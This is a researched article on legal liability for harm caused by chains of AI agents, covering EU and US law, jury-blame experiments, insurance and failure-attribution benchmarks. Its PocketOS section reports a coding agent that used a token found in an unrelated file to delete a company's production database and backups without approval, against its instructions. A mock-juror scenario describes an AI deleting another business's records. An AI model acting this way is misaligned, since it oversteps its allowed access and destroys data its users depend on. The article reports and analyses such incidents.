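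Suppose a parent asks a home assistant to organise the family's photos, and the assistant passes the job to another company's file agent, which wipes them. If the assistant's developer keeps a list of approved agents and the file agent is on it, the developer has clearly consented to the connection. If the assistant found the file agent in an open directory, the developer might say it never agreed to this connection, and the parent could reply that the developer built the assistant to make such connections. The parent's reading seems better, though courts have yet to decide. The parent may not need that argument, because a court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the assistant. An assistant that hands over irreplaceable files without keeping a copy could be defective in its own right.

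The parent would still have to prove what happened inside two companies' software, and the Directive makes this easier:

- **Disclosure.** Once the parent has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if a company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
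- **Presumed causation.** If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the parent only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The companies can rebut all these presumptions. If both are liable, the parent can claim the full amount from either. Neither can reduce its liability to the parent by pointing to a third party's contribution or to a clause in its terms of service. The company that pays can then seek reimbursement from the other, unless it is a manufacturer that built a small firm's software into its product and agreed by contract not to pursue that firm.

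None of this would recover the 100,000 euros, because the European Union's Directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, loss of non-professional data, and the losses that follow from these. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts these rights with JPMorgan Chase's warning on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting financial losses.

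Claimants' rights will also depend on where they live, at least for a while, because member states have to write the Directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria had consulted on a draft, but its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

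A private claimant generally cannot enforce a directive against a company, so in a country that misses the deadline, claimants would have to rely on older national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive where the wording allows. National laws passed on time may also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could help people harmed by complex AI systems but may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

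### Where do tools added at run time fit in the AI Act?

The EU AI Act assigns safety duties but does not itself give injured people a right to compensation. Its two main roles are the provider, who develops an AI system or has one developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses a system professionally. The Irish and Singapore firms are each the provider of their own agent. Because the Act defines deployers by use, a business that uses the purchasing agent would also be a deployer, even though the Irish firm runs it.

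These roles fit best when a company settles a system's parts before selling it. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act requires the provider and the suppliers of tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. An agent that finds a supplier in a directory halfway through a task is unlikely to have such an agreement with it. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also become its provider, but this rule is hard to apply when the system adds a tool to itself. Srinivasan notes that a deployer may not know which other agents worked on its behalf.

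A provider could reduce these problems by treating the addition of tools as part of the original design. It would assess in advance which kinds of tools its agent may add, and block the rest. That would make the provider's role clearer, but orchestrators would lose some of the flexibility that makes them useful.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more relevant to the French buyer. It would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, which can cover lost money where national law allows it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 and that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led the Parliament's work on a package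 that delayed a core part of the AI Act, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the Act. That is a reasonable objection to more safety duties, but the Act does not specify who should repay the buyer.

### PocketOS: four contributors to one deletion

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. A little over a day later the founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a test version of the system, when it ran into a problem with login credentials.

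The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web domains, but it also worked for deletions. In nine seconds, a single request removed the production data and the backups stored on the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy.

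Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirmed the main facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so customers could undo them, but its API carried them out immediately. Railway kept separate disaster backups and recovered the data, as Crane announced in a 27 April post reproduced by Tom's Hardware (2026). The company then extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

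Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that nothing had warned PocketOS of this. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave too much access. On either account, Railway's design made this mistake likely.

| Contributor | What it contributed | What would probably have prevented the loss |
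|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | Chose to delete a volume with a token meant for another purpose | Stopping to ask |
| Cursor | Ran the command without a person's approval | Mandatory approval for destructive commands |
| Railway | Offered over-broad tokens and deleted immediately | The 48-hour delay |
| PocketOS | Left the token where the agent could read it | Storing it elsewhere, and keeping recent backups with another company |

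Each row describes a factual cause of the data loss, because changing any one of them would probably have prevented it. Identifying a cause therefore would not settle who should pay. Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of the model's responsibility for later.

The agent's written "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken, deserves less weight as evidence than Crane gave it. A language model asked to explain a mistake will generate a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which may not match what led to the mistake. The command and the token's permissions are more reliable evidence. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the agent broke its written instructions but never exceeded the access it had. Companies cannot guarantee that a model will follow instructions, but they can decide what its credentials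 allow.

Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. Cursor's terms of service would be an obstacle to a claim against it. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Cursor added a warning about errors in AI suggestions and made users bear all the risks of relying on them. PocketOS could argue that a deletion carried out by the agent was not a suggestion. The EU's Directive would not help PocketOS even if the case had arisen in Europe after the new rules took effect, because PocketOS is a company and its data were professional. The rental businesses would naturally look to PocketOS first because they dealt with it, even though three other companies contributed to their loss.

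### Who should pay by default?

Srinivasan asks legislators to write explicit rules for agents that combine without direct human approval. California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not set out which of them should pay. One of Srinivasan's options is a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility. Under that presumption, the French buyer would sue the Irish firm, which would have to show why it should not pay.

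*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for this presumption. Burgess's Downstream Principle holds that whoever receives a service is responsible for accepting it, because they could have refused. The purchasing agent could have rejected the report on the bank account, so Burgess would place responsibility mainly on that agent, as a stand-in for its designer. But the principle would also make Railway responsible, because it could have refused the request to delete PocketOS's data. Burgess gives the end user final responsibility for using the whole chain, which would leave the French buyer with the loss.

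The practical case for the presumption is stronger. The Irish firm decided whether its agent could use outside services, and it could have required a second check before any payment to a new account. It can also find out more easily than the buyer which services its agent used. The buyer cannot compare checking services it has never heard of.

Who bears the loss depends largely on what the Irish firm would have to prove to escape liability. If it only had to show that the other agent made the error, the buyer would have to pursue a company in Singapore. If it had to prove that the buyer was at fault, it would in effect insure every payment. An intermediate rule would require the firm to prove that it had selected and supervised the other agent with reasonable care. That seems right for a dispute between businesses, because the firm holds the evidence and the buyer can negotiate for more protection.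 Consumers have a better claim to the stricter rule, under which the firm is liable unless it proves the buyer was at fault.

A presumption could still fall on the wrong company. In the PocketOS case it would probably fall on Cursor, although Railway could have prevented the loss by applying a delay it already used elsewhere. A presumption might also lead developers to work only with large suppliers that can afford to reimburse them, which would make it harder for small suppliers to compete. If a business builds its own system from a volunteer's free orchestrator, the presumption should fall on the business, which put the system into service.

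Joint liability would let the buyer recover the full 100,000 euros from any company that was liable, and leave the companies to divide the cost. This protects the buyer if one of them is insolvent or hard to sue. But it applies only to companies that are already liable, so in a negligence claim the buyer would still have to prove carelessness. Joint liability also gives claimants a reason to sue the US model developer, which may have contributed little to the loss but probably has the most money.

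The remaining option is to let the companies and their customers allocate losses by contract. Gabison and Xian think this is reasonable because a developer cannot anticipate every way customers will use its agent, so it may not want to accept unlimited risk. Drawing on the economist Ronald Coase, they add that courts and legislators must first clarify who is liable, so that the parties know what they are bargaining over. The Irish firm could then promise to refund misdirected payments up to a limit, charge for that promise, and obtain a similar one from the Singapore firm.

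That last step is difficult when agents choose their partners at run time. The purchasing agent may accept the Singapore firm's standard terms during a task, and those terms may well exclude liability for a wrong answer. The usual rules on electronic contracts would probably bind the Irish firm to those terms.

These approaches can be combined. The Irish firm could be liable to the buyer unless it proves that it took reasonable care, and both firms could be jointly liable if the buyer shows that both were careless. The firms could still shift the loss between themselves by contract. The Irish firm would then have a good reason to stop its agent from hiring anyone whose terms prevent the firm from recovering its loss.

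## How is fault divided, and where does the machine's share go?

Suppose the French buyer sues over the lost 100,000 euros and a court finds three parties careless. The buyer bears 10% of the fault because it never telephoned the supplier to confirm the supplier's new bank account. The Irish firm, which deployed the purchasing agent, bears 60%. The Singapore firm, which developed the sub-agent that approved the account, bears 30%. Technical evidence for such percentages can be hard to find. Even once they are settled, the buyer might recover anything from nothing to 90,000 euros, depending on how the law converts fault into damages and which firms can still pay.

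### From shares of fault to money

US states differ on how much a victim's own fault should cost the victim, and on whether one careless defendant must cover for another. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, describe four basic rules:

- **Comparative negligence** reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault.
- **Contributory negligence** denies the victim any compensation if the victim was at fault at all. Only a few states, such as Maryland, keep this rule.
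- **Proportionate liability**, also called several liability, makes each defendant pay only its own share.
- **Joint and several liability** lets the victim collect the whole of what the defendants owe from any one of them.

Many states have softened these rules with thresholds. In some, a victim gets nothing only if they bear at least half of the fault. In others, a defendant has to pay the other defendants' shares only if it bears most of the fault, for instance 51% or more.

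| Rules | Buyer recovers if both firms can pay | Buyer recovers if the Irish firm can pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence with proportionate liability | €90,000 | €30,000 |
| Comparative negligence with joint and several liability | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| Comparative negligence with joint and several liability from 51% | €90,000 | €30,000 |
| Contributory negligence with any of these | €0 | €0 |

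If the Irish firm is insolvent, joint and several liability makes the Singapore firm pay the full €90,000, though it bears only 30% of the fault, and it can seek reimbursement only from a company with no money. With the 51% threshold, the Singapore firm would not have to cover the Irish firm's share, because only the Irish firm is above the threshold. If the Singapore firm were insolvent instead, the Irish firm would owe the full €90,000 with or without the threshold.

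Some courts and statutes instead divide the missing share among everyone else who was at fault, including the victim. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court did this in proportion to fault, so shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. In the payment case, the buyer and the Singapore firm would bear the Irish firm's €60,000 share in a ratio of one to three, and the buyer would recover €75,000.

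### What mock jurors did when they could not blame the AI

The agents get no share in this calculation, but jurors may still feel that an AI system deserves some of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues studied where that blame goes, using 199 US adults recruited online as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases. In every case, the victim had lost $100,000 and was suing both the user of an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

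- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan cloned an influencer's voice and posted the recordings on a forum. A scammer played one to her husband, who paid a ransom without calling her.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition followed an AI-generated diet from a friend and ignored its warning to see a doctor. He also fasted, on the friend's own advice, and ended up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for other users. The publisher cancelled the book deal.
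- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner told an AI system to fix his website, which shared a server with a neighbour's shop. The system deleted the shop's records to free up space.

After some training on what counts as legal fault, the participants worked through three phases:

1. They divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault. They divided the fault again among the other three.
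3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator displayed the results. A third of them learned only comparative negligence and proportionate liability. The rest learned one rule under which the money jumps at a certain percentage.

In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case (69 of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks for both cases). The AI system was blamed in about 40% of judgments on the manuscript and 37% on the data loss, but in only 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet, where the researchers had given the deployer's system no causal role. Whether participants thought AI systems could plan or feel pain made little difference. One participant assigned the AI system 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted business records without asking anyone, and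 assigned its maker none.

### Why the estimate of "blame leakage" runs from 27% to 73%

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI system's share of the fault moves to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. In the first phase, three participants happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript identically: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then reassigned the AI system's 15% differently.

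| What the participant did | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the whole 15% to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised all three shares in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Raised the victim's and user's shares and cut the deployer's | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The estimate depends on whether a proportional increase counts as leakage. If the deployer should have absorbed everything, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI system, or 73%. It went to the victim alone in 23 of them, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. If a proportional increase is acceptable, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. (The proportional measure leaves out two judgments that had given the AI system all the fault.)

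The higher figure assumes that a company should answer for its AI system as an employer does for an employee. Courts do combine the fault of employees and employers. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two shares, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint liability. But the law does not treat an AI system as an employee, and a participant who raised every share in proportion was doing what many courts do with an insolvent defendant's share. The 27% is therefore better evidence that people shift blame towards victims and users. It amounts to about 7% of all judgments in the study, since most participants never blamed the AI system.

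Even the lower figure may be too high. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI system listed both times, so some of the shift could have come from participants changing their minds. Real verdict forms also have no line for the AI system, and a juror who never had the option of blaming it may divide the fault differently from someone who had that option and lost it.

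### Did the money change the verdicts?

A juror who knows that a victim with 1% of the fault will get nothing has a reason to assign 0% instead, but few participants made this kind of change. Those who had learned a rule with a threshold moved across it in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not learned one. Nine of the ten moves helped the victim. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but together the four rules raised the share of judgments on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

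The participants who did cross a threshold rarely admitted why. One raised the deployer's fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming the deployer had led the editor to believe the text would be safe, though the scenario contained no such assurance. Another lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word.

This is weaker evidence that jurors ignore the money than it first appears. Among those who learned about contributory negligence, only 14 of 58 judgments started with the victim's fault between 1% and 20%, where a small change would have preserved the claim. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, who found that real juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would end the claim. That comparison was observational, so other differences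 between the states might explain the result.

All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, read one paragraph per case and worked alone. Real jurors listen to witnesses and lawyers for days, then try to persuade each other. Deliberation might reduce leakage if a juror points out that a company chose how its product behaves, or increase it if a forceful juror dislikes the victim. The victim was also partly at fault in every scenario, so the study didn't test whether blame would leak to a blameless one.

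The larger limitation for composed systems is that all four cases involved a single AI system developed and deployed by one company. Nguyen and colleagues leave the division between developer and deployer to contract law. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on how a jury would divide fault between the Irish and Singapore firms.

### The moral crumple zone

The shift of blame to the user resembles what Elish (2019) described in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what happened. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the driver.

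One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft. French investigators listed several causes, including training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Certification rules counted the autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilots enough time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed.

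Blame for a system's failure does not always fall on its operators. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. The operators could not have known that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Elish expects operators to become moral crumple zones mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

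Elish's essay concerns public perceptions rather than legal liability, so Nguyen and colleagues add to it by asking people to apply a legal test. But their results do not show that the blame was misplaced. Elish's pilots had lost most of their practical control, whereas the editor who uploaded the novel had been careless. Her idea also doesn't cover victims, who received some of the shifted blame in the experiment.

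The idea seems most useful for agents that need human approval. Suppose a clerk at the buyer's company approves forty payments a day from the purchasing agent's short summaries. The log would record that the clerk approved the €100,000, but the clerk could not have seen how the sub-agent checked the account. A court that treated this approval as the main fault would blame the person with the least information. A developer could add an approval button mainly to produce a record of human approval.

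Earlier research on blaming machines, which Nguyen and colleagues review, has mixed results. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and an automated driver both made mistakes, people blamed the automated one less. Franklin and colleagues (2021) tested other driving situations and found the reverse. Lima and colleagues (2023) found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm from machines but expected developers to pay more. This suggests that people can blame a user and still want the company to compensate the victim.

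A real jury reached a result of that kind in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, went through an intersection in Florida and struck a parked vehicle, killing one person beside it and badly injuring another. Fortune (2025) reports that the jury mostly blamed the driver but also held Tesla responsible. According to CBT News, the jury put Tesla's share at 33% and awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, so the award against Tesla was large even though its share of the fault was modest. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending.

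### Should careless deployers and users be jointly liable?

Nguyen and colleagues propose that US legislators apply joint and several liability when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and cause a single, indivisible harm. They argue that blame often shifts to users, who usually have less money than deployers. Joint liability would still let the victim collect from the deployer. Nevada and Oregon provide precedents. Both states generally limit careless defendants' liability to their own shares but preserve joint liability for certain toxic spills.

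The ordinary argument for joint liability is that a careless defendant should bear the risk of another defendant's insolvency before the victim does. The experiment adds little to this argument, which holds whether or not blame has leaked. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, their proposal also would not help when blame leaks to the victim alone, which happened in 23 of the 97 judgments. Nor would it help if the jury put the deployer's fault at zero. A more direct remedy would be to tell jurors to treat the AI system's actions as the conduct of the company that deployed it. One participant did this without prompting, reasoning that if a machine can't be accountable, its creator should be.

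The main objection to the proposal is that it would burden small companies, which Nguyen and colleagues admit might slow innovation. They think stronger incentives to prevent harm justify that burden. However, a company with 1% of the fault could end up paying almost all the damages, and its incentive to take care would then depend little on its own conduct. The proposal also covers users. If a hospital carelessly relied on a start-up's agent and the start-up went bankrupt, the hospital could owe the start-up's share as well as its own.

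When a firm in a composed system cannot pay its share, it matters who chose that firm. The Irish firm decided which outside agents its product could hire, so it seems fair to make it cover the Singapore firm's share if necessary. The buyer, not the Singapore firm, chose the Irish firm. If the Irish firm fails, it seems fairer to divide its share between the buyer and the Singapore firm, so that the buyer recovers €75,000, than to make the Singapore firm pay €90,000. Consumers who had no realistic way to judge a developer's finances would deserve the full protection of joint liability.

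### Colorado's rule on relative fault

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, addresses fault in discrimination claims over important decisions, such as hiring, that automated technology materially influenced. Courts must divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The law does not create new joint and several liability, but it leaves any that already exists in place.

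Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, and the court puts 70% of the fault on the employer and 30% on the company that developed the screening software. If the developer is insolvent, the applicant gets $70,000 unless existing law makes the two jointly liable. The statute divides fault only between companies and adds no new way to reduce a claimant's award, so the applicant loses nothing for any fault in the software itself.

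A developer is liable under this section only if the employer used the software in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to. That protects developers from customers who misuse their products, but also gives them a reason to describe the intended uses narrowly. The statute also voids most contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's own discrimination. This departs sharply from letting companies divide such losses between themselves, although both can still buy insurance.

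The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that date. Its enforcement is uncertain because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over the act it replaces. According to LawFuel, a court stay on enforcement also covers the new law and will last until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI has yet to file. The stay probably would not prevent a court from dividing fault in a private discrimination suit, because such a suit does not depend on the state's attorney general.

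### Who can actually pay?

For a small developer, a liability policy may be worth more than everything else it owns. Insurers used to cover many AI losses under policies that did not mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk unit that writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to commercial general liability policies, which mainly cover businesses against claims that they injured people or damaged property.

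The exclusions define generative AI broadly. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition as covering any model trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. That includes the language models behind today's agents. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, they are asking because they have almost no history of AI losses to base prices on.

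The exclusions would matter most if an agent controlled a robot that injured someone. They would make little difference to the misdirected payment, because general liability policies rarely cover purely financial losses. The Irish firm would need technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers customers' losses from faulty software and services. Fenwick, a law firm, notes that such policies could cover AI failures without mentioning them, but that insurers are now removing this ambiguity, more often by excluding AI than by expressly covering it. Some express cover exists, and Insure Your Agent reports that one provider raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January 2026.

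These gaps weaken a traditional argument for making producers pay. Nguyen and colleagues quote Justice Roger Traynor, who wrote in a 1944 California case that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. A small developer that cannot buy insurance has no such way to spread the cost, and joint liability might bankrupt it without compensating the victim. Until insurers can price these risks, a buyer who wants an agent to handle large payments would do well to ask its developer for proof of insurance.

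## How reliably can investigators find the agent that caused a failure?

To put 60% of the fault on the Irish firm and 30% on the Singapore firm, a court would need evidence of what each firm's agent did wrong. The obvious source is the execution trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results that ended in the payment. An expert can easily spend half an hour on one long trace, so researchers have built tools that use a language model instead. On long traces, the best models now usually identify the agent that caused the failure, but they identify the step that caused it less than half the time. Experts also disagree about which step that is.

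### Who&When and its first results

Automated failure attribution uses the trace of a failed task to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition. An agent's mistake at a given step is decisive if correcting it would have made the task succeed, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps following correctly. If a trace contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts.

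Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark from traces of 184 failures, mostly on questions that required agents to search the web or work with files. Teams of agents assembled by an algorithm produced 126 of the traces, each with at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with five agents, and some ran to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the traces. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

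The researchers then tried three ways of searching a trace, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

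Reading the whole trace at once was the most accurate way to identify the agent that caused the failure, at 53.5%. The best method for finding the decisive step was to read the trace step by step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. On the longest traces, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the cause of most of Magentic-One's failures. A developer can use that finding to decide what to repair first, but a buyer can't use it to learn what happened to a particular payment.

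### Results for models from 2026

Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested much stronger models on the same benchmark in October 2026 (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*).

| Model | Right agent, short traces | Right step, short traces | Right agent, long traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
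| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |

These figures come from a small test. The exact percentages for the long traces are all multiples of 1/28, so there were almost certainly 28 long traces. Opus 5 therefore named the right agent in 23 traces and the right step in 10, while Opus 4.8 named the right step in 11. A difference of one trace is too small to show which model is better. The 95% confidence interval for a score of 10 out of 28 runs from roughly 21% to 54%.

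The improvement since 2025 still looks real, because GPT-4o's best step score on the long traces was about 9%. But some of it may come from newer models having seen the benchmark during training, as its labels have been public since 2025.

The gap between the agent and step scores matters more legally. Zheng and colleagues count the agent as correct if the step the model picked belongs to the agent the experts blamed, so Opus 5 blamed the right agent for the wrong action in 13 of the 28 traces. That may be enough for a developer, because it narrows the search, but a claimant in negligence has to show what a careful company would have done differently, which depends on the action. For example, if the purchasing agent misread the bank check, its developer should perhaps have required a clearer reply. If it took the account number from an unverified email, the developer should have restricted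 which sources it could use.

### Do models know more than they answer?

Zheng and colleagues also studied seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to see whether the models failed to locate the error or located it but failed to report it. They ran each trace through a model, recorded its internal activity at the end of every step, and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to pick out the failing step from that activity.

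The probes found the failing step much more often than the models' own answers did. With the largest model, Qwen 7B, the probe found it in 48% of the short traces and 29% of the long ones, compared with 14% and 7% for the best prompting method. The researchers call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap". They then located the parts of each model that tended to focus on the failing step and strengthened their influence on the parts that produce the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's own score on short traces to 30%.

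That name may be an overstatement. The probe was trained on labelled examples, while the prompted model had seen none, so the probe may have learned patterns specific to this benchmark. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives a reason to worry about this. On another benchmark, a similar probe found 78% of the errors that researchers had inserted but only 31% of those that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1, with only a prompt, found 55% of the agents' own errors. Part of the probe's drop from 78% to 31% may be due to task type, because all the coding failures had inserted errors.

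The failures in Who&When arose naturally, so this doesn't refute Zheng and colleagues. But an investigator would want to see a probe succeed on an unfamiliar system before relying on it. Outsiders also can't read the internal activity of a closed model such as Opus 5, so only its developer could use the method on it.

### High scores that prove little

Labelling natural failures is expensive, and many newer benchmarks insert an error into a run so that the source of the failure is known in advance. Who&When Pro, the successor to Who&When, contains about 12,000 failed runs, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

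Xu and Gao found that inserting an error can reveal its location. In ALFAgent, one of the systems in Who&When Pro, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped immediately after the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Naming the last step that contained reasoning would therefore score 99.7%, without any understanding of the reasoning itself. Small models trained on these labels scored 99.7% or more, against 59% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 lost about 4. A vendor could truthfully advertise one of those trained models as almost perfect, even though it might identify the wrong step in nearly every real case.

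Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. Most failures happened because the agent gave up while the task was still achievable. The researchers replayed each failed run to look for an action that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11%). That share ranged from 0% to 87% across their tests, depending heavily on the agent and the task.

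For the other failures, Naagarajan and Streif followed a convention and labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Always choosing the last step was then correct 67% to 96% of the time on the three sets made up mostly of such failures, more often than any tool they tried. They therefore recommend reporting how far a tool improves on that rule. An investigator should also check whether a tool can return "no single step", because a tool that must always pick a step will pick one for these failures too.

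### Experts disagree about the failing step

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single correct label exists for many failures. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, they hired three experts to examine 289 traces independently and mark every step that contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

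The experts often disagreed about what the agents should have done. One might think that an agent should have searched the web first, and so blame the step where it started writing code. Another might accept the decision to write code and blame a later mistake in the code. Two competent expert witnesses in a trial could disagree in the same way.

The 60% figure probably overstates the problem for a court. Experts who can mark any number of steps will disagree about how many minor faults to include, even if they agree on the main one. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave experts fuller records and asked them to name a single agent and step. Before discussion, the experts' agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. AI judges also disagree. For *ReCast* (2026), three models labelled 1,496 failures. All three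 agreed on 766, they split two to one on 346, and people reviewed the remaining 384.

In and colleagues conclude that models are better at attribution than earlier tests implied. They asked each model three times, ranked the steps by how often its answers identified them as the cause, and compared the ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short traces and 0.44 on long ones, against 0.31 and 0.13 for random guessing. These results support their conclusion for short traces. On long traces the models' rankings were still far from a perfect match, so the labels cannot fully explain their low scores.

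Benchmarks also differ in how they define responsibility. Chen and colleagues assign it at the point where failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. Under their definition, if one agent makes a mistake that a second agent was supposed to catch, the second agent is responsible for letting it through.

Suppose the purchasing agent copied the supplier's account number incorrectly, and the Singapore firm's agent then approved it. The purchasing agent is responsible under the Who&When definition, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have saved the money. Chen and colleagues' definition makes the Singapore firm's agent responsible, because the payment was still recoverable until its check failed. The two tools would name different companies from the same trace, each correctly by its own definition. A better model would not resolve this disagreement, which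 is about what a checker owes to the people who rely on it. The contract between the two firms is a better place to look.

### Fuller traces and better use of them

The Who&When benchmark recorded what each agent wrote but not everything it had read. Chen and colleagues estimate that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems and records each agent's full instructions, the messages it received and its tool results.

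They tested how much this information helped by removing it. With only the agents' outputs, their main method found the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With the full trace, it found them in 66% and 30%. Step accuracy improved more because an output often doesn't show whether an agent reasoned badly or had received bad information.

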